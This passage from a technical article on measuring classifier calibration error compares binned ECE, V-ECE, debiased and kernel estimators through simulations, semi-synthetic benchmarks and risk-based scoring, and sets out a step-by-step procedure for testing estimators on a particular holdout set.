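This can happen in the 50-question example. When the forecaster is calibrated, the correction lowers the average estimate from 0.045 to 0.028. When the true error is 0.10, it lowers the average from 0.103 to 0.094 and raises the mean absolute error from 0.049 to 0.057. If 38 of the 50 events happen, the measured gap is 0.04. The correction sets this gap to zero, as if it were noise, which is right for a calibrated forecaster but makes the estimate worse for one who is off by 0.10. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest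 that future research could produce rules for when to apply a correction.

### A test for your own holdout set

The best estimator depends on the predictions, the calibration curve and the sample size, so a published test may not apply to a particular model. An analyst can run her own test by taking the model's actual predictions and simulating outcomes from a calibration curve she chooses. She should repeat the test with several curves, because an estimator can do well on one and badly on another.

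The next table shows the average binned ECE for 200 evenly spread predictions in equal-mass bins, calculated with the normal approximation. In the overconfident case, events given probability $p$ happen with frequency $0.1 + 0.8p$. In the wave case, they happen with frequency $p + 0.1\sin(10\pi p)$.

| Curve | True error | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.099 |
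| Overconfident | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.093 | 0.122 |
| Wave | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.114 |

With five bins, the estimates for the wave and the calibrated model are almost the same, because each bin covers one full cycle of the wave and the errors cancel. With ten bins, the two estimates differ by 0.020, but all three averages are well above the true values. An analyst who tested only the calibrated and overconfident curves would prefer five bins and not notice that they miss the wave.

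These steps produce such a table for any model and any set of estimators:

1. Write down the target (absolute or squared error, top label or every class), the estimators and their settings before running anything. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that questionable choices in a simulation study can make any method look superior.

2. Gather as many of the model's predictions as possible. They don't need labels, so there may be far more of them than the holdout set contains. Draw random samples from them of the same size as the holdout set. If only the holdout predictions are available, keep them all in every sample and change only the outcomes. Resampling a small set creates exact copies, which can mislead automatic bandwidth rules.

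3. Choose at least three calibration curves. For the calibrated curve, the frequency equals the prediction. For an overconfident curve, multiply the log-odds by a number below 1. A factor of 0.7 turns a prediction of 0.90 into a frequency of 0.82. For a non-monotonic curve, sort the predictions into ten equal groups and make the frequency alternately higher and lower than the prediction by a fixed amount, without going below 0 or above 1. This also works for a confident classifier, where a wave like the one in the table would miss most of the predictions. Adjust the last two curves until the true error is at a level that matters for the decision, such as 0.04.

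4. Calculate the true error for each curve by averaging the distance between frequency and prediction over all the predictions gathered. This needs no estimator, because the frequencies are known.

5. Draw 1,000 samples for each curve, give every case a random outcome with the chosen frequency, and apply all the estimators to the same samples. If real outcomes tend to go right or wrong together, as with seats in the same election, draw them in groups too. Otherwise the test will make every estimator look more precise than it is.

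6. For each estimator and curve, report the bias, the standard deviation, the mean absolute error and the share of estimates above the truth. With 1,000 samples, this share is accurate to about three percentage points. Keep negative estimates as they are when calculating the bias of a debiased estimator. Also count the samples where an estimator gives no result. In *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies*, some calibration measures often couldn't be computed on small samples, usually because of predictions close to 0 or 1, and leaving such samples out can flatter an estimator.

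7. Repeat the test with other reasonable settings, such as half and twice the number of bins or the bandwidth, and report the lowest and highest bias for each curve.

8. Record the computing time. Three curves with 1,000 samples each require 3,000 estimates. With 1,000 cases per sample, that takes less than a second for binned ECE with equal-width bins and about 80 minutes for the default version of V-ECE.

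## How can estimators be compared on the predictions of real models?

Simulated tests can miss how real models are miscalibrated, but nobody knows a real model's true calibration error. To compare estimators on real predictions, researchers have learned a calibration curve from many real outcomes and treated it as the truth, scored estimators on held-out outcomes, and checked whether estimates change as the test set shrinks.

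### Redrawing the outcomes of real classifiers

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE, their estimator based on held-out outcomes, on "semi-synthetic" data, which combine real predictions with artificial outcomes. The predictions came from eight types of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, on 22 two-class tabular datasets and 21 tabular datasets with 3 to 26 classes. This gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers.

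They treated each classifier in the same way:

1. They trained TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, on 8,000 to 10,000 of the classifier's predictions and the real outcomes. It learned how often each class occurs at each prediction, which is a calibration curve.
2. They used this curve to assign a "true" frequency to every case in a separate test set of 915 to 10,177 cases.
3. They drew a new outcome for each test case from its true frequency, and repeated this three times.
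4. They ran every estimator on the predictions and new outcomes, and compared the results with the exact distance between the predictions and the curve.

Suppose a classifier gives an event a probability of 0.90, and TabICL has learned that such events happen 84% of the time. The new outcome is then drawn to be 1 with probability 0.84, so the gap is exactly 0.06. TabICL's curve may be wrong for the real classifier, but it is exactly right for the new outcomes because they are drawn from it. Berta and colleagues chose TabICL partly because none of the estimators uses it. V-ECE, for example, fits boosted trees by default, so using boosted trees to learn the curve would have favoured V-ECE.

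The comparison covers 17 estimators on the binary classifiers. In the next table, relative error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimates and the true calibration errors, divided by the sum of the true errors, so an estimator that always returned zero would score 100%. The ratio is the median of each estimate divided by its true error, and the last column in each group is the share of estimates above the true error. The binned estimators use 15 bins.

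| Estimator | Absolute: relative error | Ratio | Too high | Squared: relative error | Ratio | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default | 22% | 0.84 | 27% | 25% | 0.48 | 16% |
| V-ECE with Beta calibration | 22% | 0.84 | 24% | 38% | 0.48 | 16% |
| Debiased estimator | – | – | – | 25% | 0.97 | 45% |
| Binned ECE, equal-mass | 28% | 1.21 | 75% | 38% | 1.39 | 66% |
| Binned ECE, equal-width | 34% | 1.33 | 88% | 77% | 2.54 | 94% |
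| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% | – | – | – |
| Kernel estimator | 88% | 2.20 | 97% | 289% | 7.05 | 98% |

For absolute error, V-ECE is only moderately more accurate than binned ECE with equal-mass bins, but when one overestimates, the other usually underestimates. For squared error, the debiased estimator is as accurate as default V-ECE and much faster to compute. Its typical estimate is also close to the true value, while that of V-ECE is less than half the true value.

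The kernel estimator does poorly mostly because of how it uses its fitted curve. Like every plug-in estimator, it adds the curve's noise to the estimate. When Berta and colleagues used the same curve to choose the sides of V-ECE's bets, the relative error in estimating absolute calibration error fell from 88% to 31%. Both versions leave out a case's own outcome when fitting the curve at that case.

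The paper's main text and its appendix tables disagree on several figures, perhaps because they come from different runs. The numbers above are from the tables. The most important disagreement is over whether default V-ECE is significantly more accurate than the debiased estimator for squared error. The main text says it is, but the tables show no significant difference. The paper's main score divides each miss by the largest miss of any estimator on the same data, and on this score the debiased estimator is slightly better in the tables (0.09 against 0.11, where lower is better). Estimators fitted to the evaluation data were mostly too high on 69% to 98% of draws according to the main text, and on 72% to 98% according to the tables.

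With more than two classes, Berta and colleagues measured full multiclass calibration, which only five of their estimators can handle. Default V-ECE was clearly the most accurate.

| Estimator | Absolute: relative error | Ratio | Squared: relative error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default | 26% | 0.70 | 44% | 0.34 |
| V-ECE with structured matrix scaling | 37% | 0.64 | 58% | 0.25 |
| V-ECE with temperature scaling | 44% | 0.63 | 63% | 0.12 |
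| V-ECE with the kernel curve | 44% | 0.46 | 88% | 0 |
| Kernel estimator | 111% | 2.31 | 294% | 7.58 |

The only existing estimator compared with V-ECE was the kernel estimator, which did worse on both measures than always estimating zero. V-ECE's estimates were almost never too high but often much too low. When default V-ECE estimates a squared error of 0.01, the true value is likely to be about 0.03.

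### A biased estimator can still rank models well

People often want to know which of several models is best calibrated, rather than how large each error is. An estimator can rank models well but measure their errors badly, or the reverse. Suppose three models have true calibration errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. One estimator gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which are all 0.02 too high but in the right order. Another gives 0.012, 0.009 and 0.028, which are off by only 0.005 on average but rank the second model ahead of the first.

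Berta and colleagues ranked each dataset's eight models by estimated error and by true error. These results are for absolute error on the binary datasets. The isotonic estimator fits a non-decreasing calibration curve, then averages the curve's distance from the predictions.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with the truth | Pairs of models in the right order | Best model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
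| Binned ECE, equal-width | 0.79 | 85% | 59% |
| Isotonic estimator | 0.79 | 85% | 59% |
| Smooth ECE | 0.78 | 84% | 45% |
| Binned ECE, equal-mass | 0.71 | 81% | 41% |
| V-ECE, default | 0.66 | 78% | 32% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 12.5% |

Equal-width binned ECE was too high on 88% of draws, yet it ranked the models better than V-ECE did. The eight models for a dataset have test sets of the same size, so noise raises all their estimates by similar amounts and mostly doesn't change their order. V-ECE has less bias, but it may get the side of a bet wrong for one model and not for another. It is also zero for some well-calibrated models, so they tie.

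The advantage holds only in this setting. For binary squared error, default V-ECE and the isotonic estimator ranked the models about equally well, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.72. In the multiclass tests, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of 0.89 for absolute error against 0.73 for the kernel estimator. The appendix text gives lower correlations than the appendix tables, such as 0.62 instead of 0.66 for V-ECE in the binary case, but the conclusions are the same.

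When two models are compared, an estimator's bias cancels only if it is the same for both. The noise bias of binned ECE is about twice as large for predictions near 0.5 as for predictions near 0.95. An analyst who used it to compare two perfectly calibrated models, one with predictions near 0.5 and the other with predictions near 0.95, would therefore usually prefer the more confident one, although neither is better calibrated.

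The benchmark may also understate how well estimators rank real models. It draws each model's outcomes from that model's own curve, whereas real models tested on the same cases are scored against the same outcomes. Chance variation in those shared outcomes affects all the models' estimates, and part of that effect cancels when we compare them.

### How far do the benchmark's results carry over?

The benchmark depends on TabICL's curves, which contain noise. If a curve were as noisy as ten bins fitted to 10,000 outcomes, it would differ from the diagonal by about 0.01 on average even for a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions. The median true absolute error in the binary benchmark is 0.012, so much of that miscalibration could be noise that TabICL fitted. The comparison is still fair because the new outcomes follow the noisy curve. But Berta and colleagues acknowledge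 that the noise may make the curves rougher than real ones and harder for every estimator to recover.

TabICL can also miss real patterns. If a classifier's true curve oscillates too fast for TabICL to learn, the oscillation will be absent from the new outcomes, and the comparison won't penalise estimators that miss it. This favours estimators that assume smooth curves.

The results may not apply to image classifiers or language models, whose predictions can be distributed very differently. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated, so the binary results mostly concern small calibration errors. Berta and colleagues say that their significance tests are only indicative because the eight models for each dataset aren't independent tests.

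The benchmark's main limitation for someone with a small holdout set is that no test set had fewer than 915 cases, so it doesn't show which estimator is best with 50 or 200 outcomes. The median binary test set has about 3,400 cases. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread predictions, binned ECE with 15 bins averages 0.021 at that size and 0.086 with 200 cases. With 200 cases, V-ECE would have only 160 outcomes for learning the sides of its bets, instead of about 2,700. Both estimators would get worse, but the published results don't show which would worsen more.

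Researchers could fill this gap without collecting new labels by taking random samples of 50 or 200 predictions from the existing test sets and drawing outcomes from the curves that TabICL has already learned. A hospital with 200 labelled patients can't do the same for its own model, because a curve learned from 200 outcomes would be mostly noise. The hospital would have to invent several plausible curves, as in a fully simulated test.

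### Scoring estimators on real outcomes

*Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* proposes a way to compare estimators of squared calibration error without redrawing outcomes. Like rankECE, the method multiplies the residuals of two different cases, which on average gives the product of their true gaps. Estimating squared calibration error therefore becomes an ordinary regression problem, in which the input is a pair of predictions, $p$ and $p'$, and the target is the product of their residuals.

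An estimator that fits a calibration curve $\hat C$ also makes a prediction for every pair, $h(p,p') = (p - \hat C(p))(p' - \hat C(p'))$. The paper scores it on held-out cases by the average squared miss, which it calls the risk:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\Big((p_i - y_i)(p_j - y_j) - h(p_i,p_j)\Big)^2.$$

The true product of gaps has the lowest expected risk. To estimate the calibration error, the analyst sets both predictions in $h$ to the same value, which gives the squared gap, and averages the result over the cases. When predictions are continuous, no two held-out cases have the same prediction, so the risk doesn't measure $h$'s accuracy at the points where the analyst uses it. To prove that an $h$ with the lowest possible risk gives the right calibration error, the paper therefore has to assume that $h$ and the calibration curve are continuous almost everywhere. The method doesn't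 cover absolute error.

Researchers can also use the risk to choose an estimator's settings. The paper's experiments hold out 20% of the labelled cases and use the other 80% for five-fold cross-validation. For each candidate setting, such as a number of bins, the program fits the estimator on four folds and computes the risk on the fifth. It selects the setting with the lowest average risk, averages that setting's five fitted functions $h$, and applies the result to the held-out 20%.

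This wastes labels, which matters on a small dataset. With 200 labelled outcomes, 40 go into the final step, and each fit uses only 128. The final step averages $h$ over the predictions and doesn't use their outcomes, so an analyst with extra unlabelled predictions could use those instead and keep all 200 labels for fitting and tuning.

The result is only partly debiased, although the paper calls it a debiased estimate. The split stops the analyst from choosing settings that happen to fit the final cases. But noise in each fitted curve still raises the curve's squared distance from the predictions on average, as it does for binned ECE.

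### Why can't this risk pick a winner?

The random variation in the products of residuals is usually much larger than the differences between estimators. Suppose a model always says 0.9 and the event happens 80% of the time. The true product of gaps is 0.01, but the observed product of residuals is 0.01, −0.09 or 0.81, depending on the two outcomes. The observed product has a variance of 0.0288, and every estimator's risk includes this amount. The last column gives the square root of the risk times 100, as in the paper.

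| Estimated gap | Value of $h$ | Expected risk | Root of the risk × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0289 | 17.00 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 0.01 | 0.0288 | 16.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0297 | 17.23 |

An estimator that returns zero has almost the same risk as one that returns the true calibration error. For a single repeated forecast like this, the value of $h$ with the lowest risk is the one closest to the debiased estimate on the held-out cases, so the choice is as noisy as that estimate. With 200 held-out cases, a gap of zero would have a lower risk than the correct gap of 0.10 about one time in five.

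The paper's results on real image classifiers show the same lack of sensitivity. The paper compares binned estimators, the kernel estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues, and two new estimators based on kernel ridge regression, a smoothing method that penalizes complicated functions. One of the new estimators fits the products of residuals, and the other fits the gaps and then multiplies them. The next table gives the square root of the risk, times 100, for top-label calibration.

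| Estimator | DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bins | 6.14 | 20.66 | 18.67 |
| Tuned number of bins | 6.12 | 20.43 | 18.61 |
| Kernel estimator | 13.7 | 23.74 | 19.69 |
| Ridge regression on products | 6.13 | 20.52 | 18.59 |
| Ridge regression on gaps | 6.11 | 20.51 | 18.61 |

A different estimator has the lowest risk in each column, but the standard errors are about 0.12 in the first column and 0.4 in the other two, far larger than most of the differences between estimators. For full multiclass calibration on CIFAR-100, the kernel estimator ranked first for some networks and last for others. The paper concludes that no estimator dominated, and acknowledges that the risk may not be sensitive enough to rank the estimators.

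The standard errors may make the comparison look less conclusive than it is. They describe how much an estimator's risk varies between folds, and a fold that is hard for one estimator is hard for all of them. Comparing two estimators fold by fold would remove this shared variation, but the paper doesn't report this.

The risk is better at exposing very bad estimates. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-40, the kernel estimator's risk was far higher than that of the other estimators, and its estimate of the calibration error was also far from theirs. But the risk doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. In the example with a forecast of 0.9, values of 0 and 0.02 for $h$ have the same expected risk.

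### What happens when the test set shrinks?

A simpler check is to compute the same estimate on test sets of different sizes. The model stays the same, so if the average estimate changes with test set size, the estimator must be biased at some sizes. Gruber and Buettner (2022) did this with image classifiers and up to 10,000 CIFAR test images in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*. Most of the estimators they tested gave higher values on smaller test sets.

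They then recalibrated the classifiers once and estimated the calibration error before and after, using test sets of different sizes. With most estimators, the measured improvement was smaller on small test sets. It was sometimes negative, which wrongly suggested that recalibration had made the model worse.

Noise bias explains this, because it grows as recalibration removes the true error. Suppose a model's predictions are all close to 0.6 but the event happens half the time, so the true error is 0.10. Recalibration removes this error by subtracting 0.10 from every prediction. These are the average results for binned ECE with ten equal-mass bins, calculated with the normal approximation.

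| Outcomes | Before | After | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.151 | 0.126 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.123 | 0.089 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.087 |

The true improvement is 0.10 in every row. With 200 outcomes, the analyst would see only a third of it on average.

Gruber and Buettner recommend measuring the improvement with the Brier score instead. If a recalibration function never gives two different predictions the same new value, it leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so the fall in the expected Brier score equals the fall in the squared calibration error. Temperature scaling meets this condition, but histogram binning merges all the predictions in a bin and can lose useful information. Its effect on the Brier score can therefore combine better calibration with a higher refinement loss.

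In the example, recalibration lowers the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 whatever the size of the test set, and the difference of 0.01 equals the squared error that recalibration removed. With 200 outcomes, however, the standard deviation of the measured difference is about 0.007, so recalibration would appear to make the model worse in roughly one test in 12.

In their main comparison, Gruber and Buettner plot the square root of the Brier score, for which the equality no longer holds. In the example, this root falls from 0.510 to 0.500, while the root of the squared calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0. Their plotted line is stable, but in this example it would show only a tenth of the improvement. An analyst should subtract the Brier scores before taking any square root.

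A stable estimator can still be inaccurate. An estimator that always returned 0.05 would be perfectly stable. The root of the Brier score is also stable, but it is an upper bound on the root of the squared calibration error and can be very loose. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day, the bound is 0.5, while the true error is 0. Binned ECE can also be stable and wrong if its bins are wide enough for opposite errors to cancel at every sample size.
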